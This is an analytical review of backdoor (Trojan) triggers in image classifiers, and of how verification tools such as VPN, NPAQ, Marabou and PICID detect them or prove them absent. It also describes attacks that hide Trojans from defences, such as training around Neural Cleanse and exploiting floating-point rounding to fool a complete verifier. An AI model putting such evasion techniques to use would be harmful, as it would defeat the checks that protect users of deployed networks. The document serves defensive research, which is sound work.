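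Correct labels don't fully explain whether a trigger survives adversarial training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, also left the labels correct when they stamped a 3×3 checkerboard on CIFAR-10 images, and they varied how much adversarial training could change each pixel. With a bound of 12/255, the trigger still worked on 100% of images. At 16/255 its success rate fell to almost zero, though accuracy on clean images dropped to about 70%. A change of 16/255 per pixel is far too small to produce a black-and-white checkerboard, so a certificate at that bound would not have covered the trigger, and the improvement came from what the network had learned.

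The type of change used in training also mattered. When the training program shifted pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, the checkerboard's success rate fell to 3%, with clean accuracy at 84%. Gao and colleagues suspect that shifting distorts the patch. Shifting did little against a faint cartoon image blended over the whole photograph, but ordinary adversarial training at only 4/255 cut that trigger's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use, Gao and colleagues combined the two. Across seven triggers, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

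Later attacks can get around adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a Trojan whose success didn't fall, although the networks became much more robust to ordinary adversarial examples. More robustness also doesn't steadily remove triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a search for such triggers in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The trigger found in a network trained at an L2 bound of 1 worked on 20% of images, but a different search method found one that worked on 60% in a network trained at a bound of 3.

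An attacker who controls the training can use robustness to hide a Trojan. A program named Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that forces a label, and reports a possible Trojan if that patch is unusually small. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained an ImageNet classifier to respond to a trigger but not to the patches that Neural Cleanse found. The smallest patch the program could then find was larger than on a clean network, while the real trigger worked on 99.94% of images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

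## How is a network checked for a trigger, known or unknown?

A defender who knows the trigger can count exactly how often it succeeds on any set of images, but an attacker will use other images. Abad and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an input stamped with the trigger receives the target label.

Suppose the defender tests the trigger on 300 images, drawn at random from those the network doesn't already give the target label, and the trigger fails on every one. If the trigger's true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. The defender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. With no successes, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so 3,000 failures in a row would put the rate below 0.1%. If the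 trigger had worked on three of the 300 images, the bound would be about 2.6%.

This bound holds only for images drawn from the same source as the sample. If the defender photographed all 300 street signs by day, it does not apply to photos taken at night.

### Counting every input on which a known trigger works

In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) estimate how many inputs a given trigger works on, out of all possible inputs rather than a sample. Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every hidden neuron outputs one of two values. They shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and made each pixel black or white. With the trigger's pixels fixed, 96 pixels can vary, so there are 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible images.

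NPAQ translates the network into a Boolean formula and adds the conditions that the trigger pixels have the trigger's values and the output is the target label. Each image that meets these conditions should correspond to one solution of the formula, but the translation introduces extra variables that can inflate the number of solutions. For example, only one setting of two pixels makes both of them white, but a standard circuit for this condition has a spare output that can be 0 or 1, so the formula has two solutions. Baluta and her co-authors prove that their translation lets them count each setting of the input pixels once, whatever values the extra variables take.

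An exact count would take too long, because the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula, so NPAQ estimates the count. It splits the solutions at random into many buckets of roughly equal size, lists every solution in one bucket, and multiplies that bucket's total by the number of buckets. The user chooses an error factor and a confidence level. At the default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. An estimate of 10% could mean a true share from 5.6% to 18%, with up to a one-in-five chance that the share lies outside that range. On three test formulas, counting with a factor of 1.1 took about 16 times as long and gave nearly the same counts.

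Baluta and colleagues planted Trojans in twenty networks and saved each network at three stages of training. These are three results for networks with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons:

| Target label | Training stage | Success on stamped test digits | Success on all possible stamped inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | epoch 10 | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| 0 | epoch 30 | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| 9 | epoch 30 | 77.7% | 0.19% |

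The last two columns can differ so much because the full count gives every black-and-white pattern equal weight, and almost all of these patterns are noise that nobody would submit to a digit reader. The sample of test digits is the better guide for ordinary use, since the trigger that works on 0.19% of all patterns works on 77.7% of those digits. The full count matters more when an attacker can also choose the rest of the image, and 0.19% of 2⁹⁶ is still about 10²⁶ usable images.

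A count of zero would prove that the trigger does not work on any input, which is a much stronger result than any sample can give. NPAQ did not return a count of zero for any of the sixty saved networks. For 55 of them it found inputs on which the trigger works, and on the other five it ran past its 24-hour limit.

### Searching for an unknown patch with VPN

If the defender doesn't know the trigger, stamping and counting would have to cover every patch it might be. Nobody can stamp all 256⁹ (about 4.7 × 10²¹) possible 3×3 patches at one position on even one image, so the search over pixel values needs a solver. The number of images needed would still be manageable. To be 95% confident about a thousand candidate triggers at once, the defender must make the chance of missing each one a thousand times smaller, which takes 986 images instead of 300. For all 256⁹ patches, about 5,300 images would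 be enough.

VPN, the tool by Sun and colleagues, gives this search to an ordinary neural-network verifier. It works as follows:

1. Take a test image that the network labels correctly.
2. Choose a position for the patch and a target label.
3. Let the patch pixels take any value, keep the other pixels as they are, and have the verifier look for values that produce the target label.
4. If the verifier proves that there are none, move on to the next label or position.
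5. If it returns a patch, stamp that patch on the whole test set. If the patch misses at most k images, report it as a trigger and stop.
6. Otherwise, add a constraint that excludes those exact pixel values, and return to step 3.

If VPN tries every position and label for an image and finds no working trigger, it marks the image as impossible to poison. After k + 1 such images, it reports that the network is free of poisoning. A trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1, so a complete search of those images would have found it.

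Sun and colleagues tried VPN on the two smallest of their four poisoned digit classifiers, which have ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons. With their sixteen images and k = 15, a patch passes step 5 if it works on the one image it came from, so step 6 never came into play. The verifier was looking for an adversarial patch for a single digit, but the patches it returned worked on most other digits too:

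| Patch | 10-neuron layers | 20-neuron layers | Convolutional, 75,242 parameters | Convolutional, 746,138 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted white square | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| First patch found on the 10-neuron network | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| Second patch found on the 10-neuron network | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| Third patch found on the 10-neuron network | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
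| Patch found on the 20-neuron network | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

These rates slightly overstate the effect because they include real sevens as successes. The patches differed from the planted square, and some were in a different position.

The two convolutional columns show how Sun and colleagues handle networks that are too large for the verifier. They train a small network on the same data, search it for a trigger, and try that trigger on the large network. The poisoned training data plants the Trojan in both networks, so a patch that works on one has a good chance of working on the other. This method requires the suspect training data, so a defender who has received only the finished network can't use it.

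They repeated the exercise on German traffic signs, with the Firefox logo as the planted trigger and "turn right" as the target label. The logo worked on 100% of stamped images. A second verifier, nnenum, took 5,108 seconds to find a patch on the smaller of two convolutional networks. The patch sent just over 30% of the test images to "turn right", compared with about 2% for an even spread over the 43 classes. The same patch worked on 60% of the images on the larger network, which has 494,251 parameters. The patch is much weaker than the logo, but strong enough to raise suspicion.

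### Why VPN's "poisoning free" verdict is unsafe

The search for one position and label has a time limit, which was 1,800 seconds in the digit experiments. If it reaches the limit, it returns "invalid", the same answer it returns when the verifier has proved that no patch exists. The outer loop therefore counts an image on which the verifier ran out of time as impossible to poison, and enough such images lead to the verdict that the network is free of poisoning.

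This problem could arise in practice. The traffic-sign search took 5,108 seconds, so with a limit of 1,800 seconds, VPN would have stopped it early and recorded that position as having no trigger. A simple fix is for VPN to return "unknown" after a time-out and count only proofs towards the verdict.

Time-outs would also be common if k were small. Step 6 excludes a single combination of pixel values, but the verifier treats brightness as continuous. After the tool excludes a patch with a pixel at 0.5000, the verifier can return one with that pixel at 0.5001, which will almost certainly fail on the same images. The loop could repeat this indefinitely. Excluding a whole region around each failed patch would be faster, but the tool would then have to prove that no patch in the region works.

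The printed algorithm also tries every label, including the one the image already has. The image's own pixels produce that label unchanged, so with k = 15 the algorithm would immediately report them as a trigger. The program Sun and colleagues ran presumably skips this label.

These faults affect only claims that a network has no trigger, because anyone can confirm a trigger that VPN found by stamping it on images. Sun and colleagues report no run that ended in such a claim. Even on networks trained on clean data, VPN found patches that worked as triggers.

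### Solving for several images at once

VPN looks for a patch that works on one image and only afterwards tries it on the rest. Pham and Sun put a group of K images into one problem from the start. For a given patch position, they write down a set of constraints for each image:

- The patch pixels lie between 0 and 1 and have the same values in every image.
- The pixels outside the patch have the values of that particular image.
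- Every neuron stays within bounds that the program has computed for that image.
- The score of the target label is higher than every other score.

A solver then looks for patch values that satisfy all K sets together. If there are none, no patch at that position works on all K images. The program repeats this for every position and returns SAFE if it rules out all of them. It often doesn't need all K images, because a position is ruled out as soon as no patch there works on one of the images.

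The neuron bounds come from DeepPoly, which approximates each ReLU by enclosing it between two straight lines. In the earlier two-pixel example, the network outputs the target label when |b − a| is below 0.3, and the patch covers pixel b. For the images with a = 0 and a = 1, b − a never changes sign as b varies, so neither ReLU switches between its two states and the bounds are exact. The solver finds that no value of b produces the target label on both images, so the answer for this pair is SAFE.

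For an image with a = 0.5, the sign of b − a depends on b, so either ReLU can be active or inactive, and DeepPoly replaces each with the region between zero and a sloping line. The two slopes cancel when the program adds the neurons' outputs. The bounds then allow the ordinary score to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, whatever b is, so the constraints no longer exclude any patch. The solver could return b = 0.9, where the real score is 0.4 and the network does not predict the target label.

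Because of such false alarms, the program tries each returned patch on the K images. If the patch fails, the program runs a numerical search. For each image, it measures how far the target label's score falls short of the highest other score, then adds up the shortfalls and adjusts the patch to reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, the patch works on all K images and the program returns UNSAFE. If the search fails, the program leaves that position unresolved and checks the others. If none of them yields a trigger, it returns UNKNOWN for the group.

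### From five images to a success rate

A SAFE answer for five images means that no patch works on all five. A patch that works on 90% of images would be enough for an attacker, but it can easily fail on one of the five. Pham and Sun address this by repeating the check on new random groups of images.

If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random group with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A sound verifier can't return SAFE for such a group, so if the trigger exists, at most 41.0% of random groups can get that result. If clearly more than 41.0% do, there is no such trigger.

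To decide when the share is clearly higher, Pham and Sun use the *sequential probability ratio test*. It compares two hypotheses after every round and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough. They place the hypotheses 0.01 on either side of the critical value of 0.4095, so the true share of SAFE rounds is either 0.4195 (no trigger) or 0.3995 (trigger). The test keeps a ratio of how well "trigger" explains the results compared with "no trigger":

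- The ratio starts at 1.
- A SAFE round multiplies it by 0.3995/0.4195, or about 0.952.
- Any other round multiplies it by 0.6005/0.5805, or about 1.034.
- With error probabilities of 1%, the network passes when the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.

If every round is SAFE, the ratio first falls below 0.0101 after 95 rounds, which is the number Pham and Sun report for target label 0 on their running example, the network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. Label 8 took 98 rounds, label 3 100, label 5 117 and label 2 188. By the same arithmetic, 55 of the 188 rounds for label 2 were not SAFE. The other 71% were SAFE, still far above the critical 41%.

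Unlike in VPN, a time-out here can't produce a false SAFE verdict, because an UNKNOWN round counts against the network. A time-out can still delay or prevent a SAFE verdict.

The choice of K, the number of images per round, is a compromise. With one image, the program would nearly always find an adversarial patch. With many images, even a very good trigger would usually fail on at least one, so SAFE answers would be common whether or not a trigger existed. The test would then need a huge number of rounds to distinguish the two cases.

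The test is also slower than it needs to be. Its two hypotheses are so close that it needs most of its 95 rounds to distinguish a share of 42% from one of 40%, although the observed share is 100%. If a 90% trigger existed, the chance of six SAFE rounds in a row would be at most 0.4095⁶, or 0.5%. A defender who had planned a test of six rounds could have ruled out the trigger with more than 99% confidence. The table gives both figures for the four settings that Pham and Sun tried, with the test's other parameters unchanged.

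| Images per round | Success rate to rule out | Largest possible share of SAFE rounds if such a trigger exists | Fewest rounds in Pham and Sun's test | Unbroken SAFE rounds needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 41.0% | 95 | 6 |
| 10 | 90% | 65.1% | 150 | 11 |
| 5 | 80% | 67.2% | 155 | 12 |
| 10 | 80% | 89.3% | 206 | 41 |

The shorter plan works only if every round comes out SAFE. For a case like label 2, the defender would have to plan more rounds, though still well under 188, and allow some failures. The number of rounds matters because each one can take minutes, and many of the harder tasks ran out of time.

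### What Pham and Sun proved about real networks

In their largest experiment, they checked 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data against 3×3 patches for all ten target labels, which makes 510 tasks. Each task used a single group of images instead of the sequential test. The group was the first 100 test images, minus any that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. The program proved 455 tasks (89%), including every task for the six largest networks, three of them convolutional and one with 1,024 neurons per layer.

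Each of these proofs shows only that no 3×3 patch works on all of roughly ninety images. A trigger with a 90% success rate would work on all ninety only about once in 13,000 times, so the proof would almost never rule it out. Even a 99% trigger would miss at least one of the ninety about 60% of the time. The 89% therefore shows that the solver can handle these networks, but it is little evidence that they have no effective trigger.

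The evidence about success rates comes from a smaller experiment in which Pham and Sun ran the full procedure on six networks, each with at most five hidden layers of 50 neurons. With five images per round and a success rate of 90%, three networks passed for all ten target labels and a fourth passed for nine. All four use ReLU or sigmoid neurons. The two networks with tanh neurons did worse, probably because DeepPoly's bounds are looser for that function. At a success rate of 80%, more tasks timed out, and the program found triggers for two labels in one of the tanh networks, although nobody had planted any.

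Running times varied widely. In the large experiment, the 45 small networks took between 14 seconds and just under six hours per target label on a 16-core machine, and the six larger ones between about six minutes and four hours. The full procedure took much longer relative to the size of the network:

| Network | 5 images, 90% | 10 images, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 10 ReLU neurons | 32 minutes | 69 minutes |
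| 3 layers of 10 sigmoid neurons | 47 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 5 layers of 50 ReLU neurons | 5.7 hours | 10 hours (limit) |
| 5 layers of 50 sigmoid neurons | 7.9 hours | 10 hours (limit) |

Pham and Sun also tested whether the program could recover a planted trigger. They trained 45 more networks on data in which 20% of the images had a white 3×3 square in one corner. The attack failed in 12 of them, where either the square worked on fewer than 80% of images or the network gave every image the target label. For each of the other 33, the program found the exact white square, in 50 seconds on average.

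That is a perfect record on the Trojans that worked, but the conditions were favourable. Pham and Sun kept only images on which the planted square succeeded, so they knew that a trigger for the whole group existed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't select images this way, but random groups of five would be a reasonable substitute. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all five in 59% of draws, and the chance that none of five draws gives such a group is only about 1%. The numerical search might still return a different patch that works on those five images, as VPN's search did. The program would then have to try the patch on the full test set and, if it failed, draw another group.

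### What a SAFE verdict covers

For the running example and target label 0, the final SAFE verdict means, with an error probability of about 1%, that no 3×3 patch makes the network label 90% or more of the test digits as 0. A patch here overwrites the same nine pixels with the same values in every image. The test digits are the 10,000 in MNIST, excluding those the network misclassifies or already labels as 0.

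The 1% error probability applies only to triggers that work on at least 90.3% of images. At that success rate, the share of SAFE rounds falls to 0.3995, the lower of the test's two hypotheses. The 1% also applies to each target label separately, so the error probability for the claim that the network has no such trigger for any of the ten labels could be as high as about 10%.

The claim doesn't cover a trigger that works on 85% of digits, however certain the verdict is. It also doesn't cover a trigger that turns only threes into zeros, because threes make up about a tenth of the images. *BadNets* already described Trojans that affect a single class. Pham and Sun suggest checking for them by restricting the images to that class. A defender who doesn't know which class is affected would have to repeat the procedure for all ninety pairs of original and target labels.

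Ruling out every 3×3 trigger does not always rule out smaller ones either. A 2×2 trigger leaves the other five pixels of a 3×3 square unchanged in each image, whereas a 3×3 patch sets them to the same values in every image. A 2×2 trigger could therefore work on every image even if no single 3×3 patch does. This hardly matters in the corner of a digit image, where the surrounding pixels are nearly always black, but it could matter near the centre.

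No later tool seems to have replaced this procedure. In his September 2026 review of the formal work on Trojans, Wurm named it as the verification method for triggers of this kind and mentioned no successor. But researchers have improved the step where it loses the most precision. Pham and Sun's constraints connect the K copies of the network only through the shared patch pixels, and each copy has separate bounds after that. Banerjee and Singh identify this as a source of imprecision in earlier tools for shared perturbations. Their tool, RACoon, also uses the relations between copies at every hidden layer, and proved more than the best earlier tools across a range of networks and datasets.

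## Why does finding a trigger tell more than proving that one is absent?

A search through all 3×3 patches in the bottom-right corner might end with a patch that turns 95% of the test digits into sevens, or with a proof that no patch there turns 90% of them into sevens. The patch is enough to show that the network is exploitable. The proof leaves open whether a trigger outside this set of patches works. The proof is also harder to check than the patch and gives the defender less to act on.

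### Which broader claims each result settles

Suppose a trigger "works" if its success rate is at least 90%. The following claims run from narrow to broad, and each one includes the claim before it:

- No 3×3 patch in the bottom-right corner works.
- No 3×3 patch at any position works.
- No fixed change to nine or fewer pixels works.
- No trigger of any kind works.

The patch with the 95% success rate disproves all four claims, as well as the claim that no trigger reaches 50%. A proof of the first claim does not settle the other three or rule out a corner patch that works on 85% of digits.

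A trigger found in one family also refutes the claim that any broader family has none, and a proof that the family has none also covers any narrower family. Finding a trigger tells defenders more because they usually want to know whether the network has any usable trigger at all. One trigger answers that question, but a proof about one family doesn't rule out triggers outside it. A defender who only wants to know whether one particular white square works would learn as much from a "no" as from a "yes".

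The claim a patch disproves also depends on which images it works on. A patch that works on a single image of a digit disproves only the claim that the network has no trigger tailored to that image, and that claim is false for most networks anyway. VPN's patches, for example, became evidence of a shared trigger only when Sun and colleagues stamped them on the whole test set.

### Checking a trigger and checking a proof

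To check a reported 3×3 trigger, a person needs the network, the nine pixel values, the position and some images. The check takes one forward pass per image, and it works even if the trigger came from a faulty verifier or a lucky guess.

When two tools in VNN-COMP disagree about a specification, Kaulen and colleagues explain, the organisers run the reported counterexample through the network themselves and ignore the output the tool recorded for it. If the counterexample holds up, the dispute is settled. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers have no comparable test for the "proved" answer.

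Isac, Barrett and colleagues knew of no verifier that backed such an answer with evidence someone else could check. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), they added this ability to the Marabou verifier, using Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If a set of linear conditions has no solution, one can always multiply the conditions by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

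In the two-pixel network, a shared trigger would need b < 0.3 to work on the image with a = 0, and 0.7 < b to work on the image with a = 1. Adding the two inequalities gives b + 0.7 < b + 0.3, which is impossible. The multipliers on the inequalities (here 1 and 1) are the certificate that no shared trigger exists. Finding suitable multipliers can take a long search, but checking them only requires adding up the multiplied inequalities.

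A ReLU complicates this, because its conditions are linear only within each of its two states. Where either state is possible, the verifier splits the problem, and the certificate becomes a tree with a set of multipliers at the end of each branch. For the image with a = 0.5, suppose the defender wants a proof that the ordinary score, |b − 0.5|, never reaches 0.6:

- If b is at least 0.5, the score is b − 0.5. Since b is at most 1, the score is at most 0.5.
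- If b is below 0.5, the score is 0.5 − b. Since b is at least 0, the score is again at most 0.5.

The checker confirms that the two branches cover every case and that a score of 0.6 leads to a contradiction in both.

Isac and colleagues tried this on 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, testing four properties of each network. Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of the 180 queries. The certificates had over 1.46 million branch ends in total, and the checker rejected 77 of these, spread over 16 queries. A second solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed, in less than 20 seconds each, that none of the 77 had a counterexample. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average.

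The size of these certificates depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A 3×3 trigger takes only nine numbers and a position to describe, however large the network is. Better engineering may never remove this difference in size. As Isac and colleagues point out, a method that gave every "absent" answer a short certificate would settle a major open problem by proving that NP equals co-NP. The trigger's advantage depends on checking it against a finite list of test images instead of a continuous region.

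### How many proofs come with a certificate that holds up

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) extended Marabou to write its proofs in a standard format that a separate program, Carcara, can check. They ran it on four groups of networks, the largest with 1,024 neurons. The table gives the results for the faster, parallel version.

| Benchmark | "Absent" answers | Proof fully confirmed | Gap or error in the proof | Checker ran out of time or memory | No proof written |
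|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST digits | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Carcara confirmed 527 of the 598 "absent" answers, or 88%. Isac and colleagues report over 99%, which fits the proofs that Carcara finished checking. The 54 answers without a proof come from a preparatory step that the certificates don't cover.

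Marabou showed that at least one "absent" answer was wrong by finding a counterexample for the same query. A user's only warning would have been the gaps in PICID's proof for that query, which marked the parts of the search where the error could lie.

This reliability makes verification slower and limits it to smaller networks. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, settled all 180 ACAS Xu queries, but its own checker confirmed proofs for only 58 of its 135 "absent" answers. The leading verifiers handle larger networks than PICID can by using approximations that are hard to turn into detailed proofs. Proving the verifier correct would make certificates unnecessary, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is large and complex software.

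### False proofs from well-known verifiers

Most "proved" answers still come without a certificate, and an error in one can be hard to notice. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a vision transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2023. Marabou returned "proved" for 100% of the specifications, and no entrant could refute any of them. Marabou's result was later found to be unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver. Comparing the tools' answers could not have exposed the error, since none of them had a counterexample. This is another reason for caution about ACT's perfect score on the small transformers in 2026.

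Zhou and colleagues therefore built specifications they knew were false. For each one, they picked a random altered input near the edge of the allowed range and trained the network to mislabel it by a narrow margin, while using adversarial training to teach the network to label the other altered inputs correctly. They then searched for these planted counterexamples with strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only those that every attack missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports any of these specifications as proved has made an error.

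Three well-known tools returned false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of the 206 specifications, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for ten each in their worse settings. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither could run the transformers. All the false proofs involved networks with average pooling, tanh neurons or attention. None of the tools returned a false proof on plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, so the evidence doesn't suggest that verifiers are generally unreliable.

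The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which computed wrong bounds for some average-pooling layers without warning. A defender who ran both tools as a cross-check would have got the same false result from each. VNN-COMP has since added a version of SoundnessBench and a second benchmark whose correct answers the organisers know in advance.

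### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Even a verifier without errors can produce a proof that doesn't apply to the program that runs. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the intermediate results. The program therefore computes a slightly different function, which can vary from one machine to another.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit rounding to hide a Trojan from a leading complete verifier. The verifier's guarantee holds only if the network runs in exact arithmetic and the verifier itself is reliable, and in practice neither is certain. They proposed a simple defence against this attack but expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

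In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can be right about the exact-arithmetic network and still be wrong about the deployed one. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A certificate wouldn't remove this problem. The proof checker Carcara uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which guards against rounding errors in the proof, but the statement it confirms is still about the exact-arithmetic network.

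Zombori and colleagues note that networks trained in the ordinary way usually tolerate rounding well. The danger is a network built to exploit rounding. This matters more for Trojans than for most uses of verification, because a defender looking for a Trojan already suspects that the supplier may be dishonest.

A test with a trigger largely avoids the problem if the defender stamps the trigger on images and runs them through the deployed program, because the result then applies to the program that people will use. Rounding could still determine the label of an image very close to the boundary between two labels, but it is unlikely to explain why a patch changes the labels of thousands of images.

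### What a defender can do with a trigger

A defender who confirms a trigger learns which label it forces and which pixels it uses. They can then reject the network, blank out those pixels in every image, or train the network further on correctly labeled images stamped with the trigger. They can test a repair by stamping the trigger on new images.

Such a repair may be incomplete. Abad and colleagues found that retraining against one trigger can leave other input changes that force the same label. Blanking out pixels can miss the planted trigger, because some of the patches VPN found were not where the trigger was.

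Zhou and colleagues gave the developers of auto_LiRPA the failing test cases, and the developers used them to fully correct the pooling error. A Trojan is harder to repair completely because it is spread over a network's weights, while the pooling error came from one line of faulty reasoning in ordinary software. A proof that a trigger is absent gives the defender nothing to repair, but it narrows down where to search next.

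### How much a proof lowers the chance of a Trojan

An invented example shows how much the size of the family matters. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 networks from some source contain a Trojan, and a verifier checks a family of triggers that has a 20% chance of including the one an attacker chooses.

Of the 100 Trojaned networks, 20 have their trigger in the family, so a sound verifier can't pass them. The other 80 can pass, along with the 900 clean networks. A network that passes has an 8.2% chance (80 in 980) of containing a Trojan. If the family covered 90% of the attacker's likely triggers, only 10 Trojaned networks could pass, and the chance would fall to 1.1% (10 in 910).

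In practice some of the other 980 networks would fail too, because the verifier timed out or because a network had a trigger in the family without anyone planting it. This doesn't change the 8.2%, as long as clean networks and those with a Trojan outside the family fail at the same rate.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of a check that sometimes misses a trigger it should have caught:

| Share of likely triggers in the family | Chance of a Trojan after a sound proof | Chance if the check misses 5% of triggers in the family |
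|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.6% |

When a verifier checks only a narrow family of triggers, improving its reliability makes almost no difference, and the defender gains far more by widening the family. Reliability starts to matter once the family covers most of the triggers an attacker might use.

The share in the first column is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure it. It also depends on whether the attacker knows which family the defender checks. An attacker who does can choose a trigger outside that family, which brings the share to zero and leaves the chance at 10%.

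A confirmed trigger shows that the network is exploitable, regardless of these estimates. Anyone who can put the trigger on the network's inputs can exploit it, whether the chance of a Trojan beforehand was 10% or 0.1%. Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it, because clean networks can have triggers too.

### When a proof settles the question

A proof is decisive if the family of triggers it covers contains everything an attacker can do. Suppose a digit reader takes its images from a trusted archive, and an outsider can alter only a 3×3-pixel area in one corner, which the scanner records in pure black and white. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible patches. Trying each of them on 10,000 digits takes about 5.1 million forward passes and doesn't need a verifier. If none works, the defender has ruled out every shared trigger available to that outsider for those digits. This is more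 useful than finding one trigger, which wouldn't show how many of the other 511 patches also work.

Verification researchers often choose problems whose inputs are bounded in this way. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a property that covers the full range of each one covers every case the network can receive. Few image classifiers have such tight limits on their inputs.

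A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, even when a program reports it the same way as a proof. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP 2025 entrant, samples inputs to look for violations. If it finds none, it can return the same answer as a verifier that has a proof, and its documentation describes this answer as "high-confidence but unsound". Such a search can miss violations that do exist. In SoundnessBench, thousands of attack steps from a thousand starting points missed every hidden counterexample.

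A search that finds nothing can still be evidence. If a search were known to find 95% of the triggers in a family, an empty result would lower the chance of a Trojan by the amount in the last column of the table above. But researchers can measure that rate only on triggers they planted themselves, such as the white squares that Pham and Sun's program recovered. An attacker can design a Trojan to evade the search, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did against Neural Cleanse.

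### What each outcome supports

A verifier's results on a set of queries usually include all three possible outcomes. On the 180 ACAS Xu queries, Isac and colleagues report 45 counterexamples and 110 "absent" answers for PICID, which left 25 queries unsettled. For a check of a trigger family, the outcomes support different conclusions:

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
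| Trigger found, and confirmed by stamping it on images | The network is exploitable with this trigger, at the measured success rate. Any claim that no such trigger exists in a family containing it is false. | Whether someone planted it, and whether other triggers work |
| Proved absent | No trigger in the family reaches the stated success rate on the stated images, if the verifier is sound and the deployed network matches the one it modelled. | Triggers outside the family, lower success rates and other images |
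| Unknown, timed out, or a search that found nothing | No proof either way. An empty search is weak evidence of absence if the search reliably finds similar triggers. | Whether the family contains a working trigger |

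## Does a trigger found in a network show that someone planted it?

A working trigger shows that an attacker can exploit a network, but not that someone sabotaged it. To conclude that someone did, a defender also needs a reason to think the trigger would not have worked otherwise.

How much it matters whether a trigger was planted or accidental depends on what the defender has to decide. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, argue that users should discard a sabotaged network but can keep one with an accidental trigger if they use it with care, and that the maker of such a network deserves no blame. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* treats the two as equally dangerous, because an attacker can exploit either. Whoever plants a trigger knows it from the start, while an attacker who wants to use an accidental one has to search for it. The search requires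 a copy of the network and some ordinary images, so it is a low barrier when anyone can download the network.

### Triggers in networks trained on clean data

Sun and colleagues trained clean versions of their four digit classifiers and ran VPN with the same settings as before. They found a patch for label 2 in the clean network with ten layers of 10 neurons. With the patch stamped on the test images, this network labelled 57.3% of them as 2, and the clean network with 20-neuron layers labelled 68.2% as 2. About a tenth of the images are real 2s. If those all kept their label, the patch changed the labels of roughly 52% of the other digits in the first network and 65% in the second.

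VPN's patches succeeded less often on the clean networks than on the poisoned ones, but a lower success rate doesn't show that a network is clean. With these settings, VPN doesn't search for the strongest patch, so stronger ones may exist for the clean networks.

Pham and Sun found triggers for labels 2 and 5 in a clean network with three hidden layers of ten tanh neurons, with the required success rate set at 80%. They had expected to find none, and call the result slightly surprising.

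### Why a clean network can have a trigger

Pham and Sun suggest that the two triggers are universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that alter a network's output on many inputs. They add that the 80% requirement was fairly low. Universal perturbations are the most likely explanation, since the training data contained no trigger, but the term is mostly a name for the result and doesn't explain why one change works on so many images.

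A trigger can exist without anyone planting it, even in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each of nine corner pixels has a weight of 0.4 in favour of label 2 over the correct label. The corner is normally black, so a white patch there raises the score of label 2 by 3.6 relative to the correct label on every image. This changes the label of every image where the correct label was ahead by less than 3.6. In a network with several layers, the effect varies from image to image, but the patch still works as a trigger if the effect is large enough on most of them.

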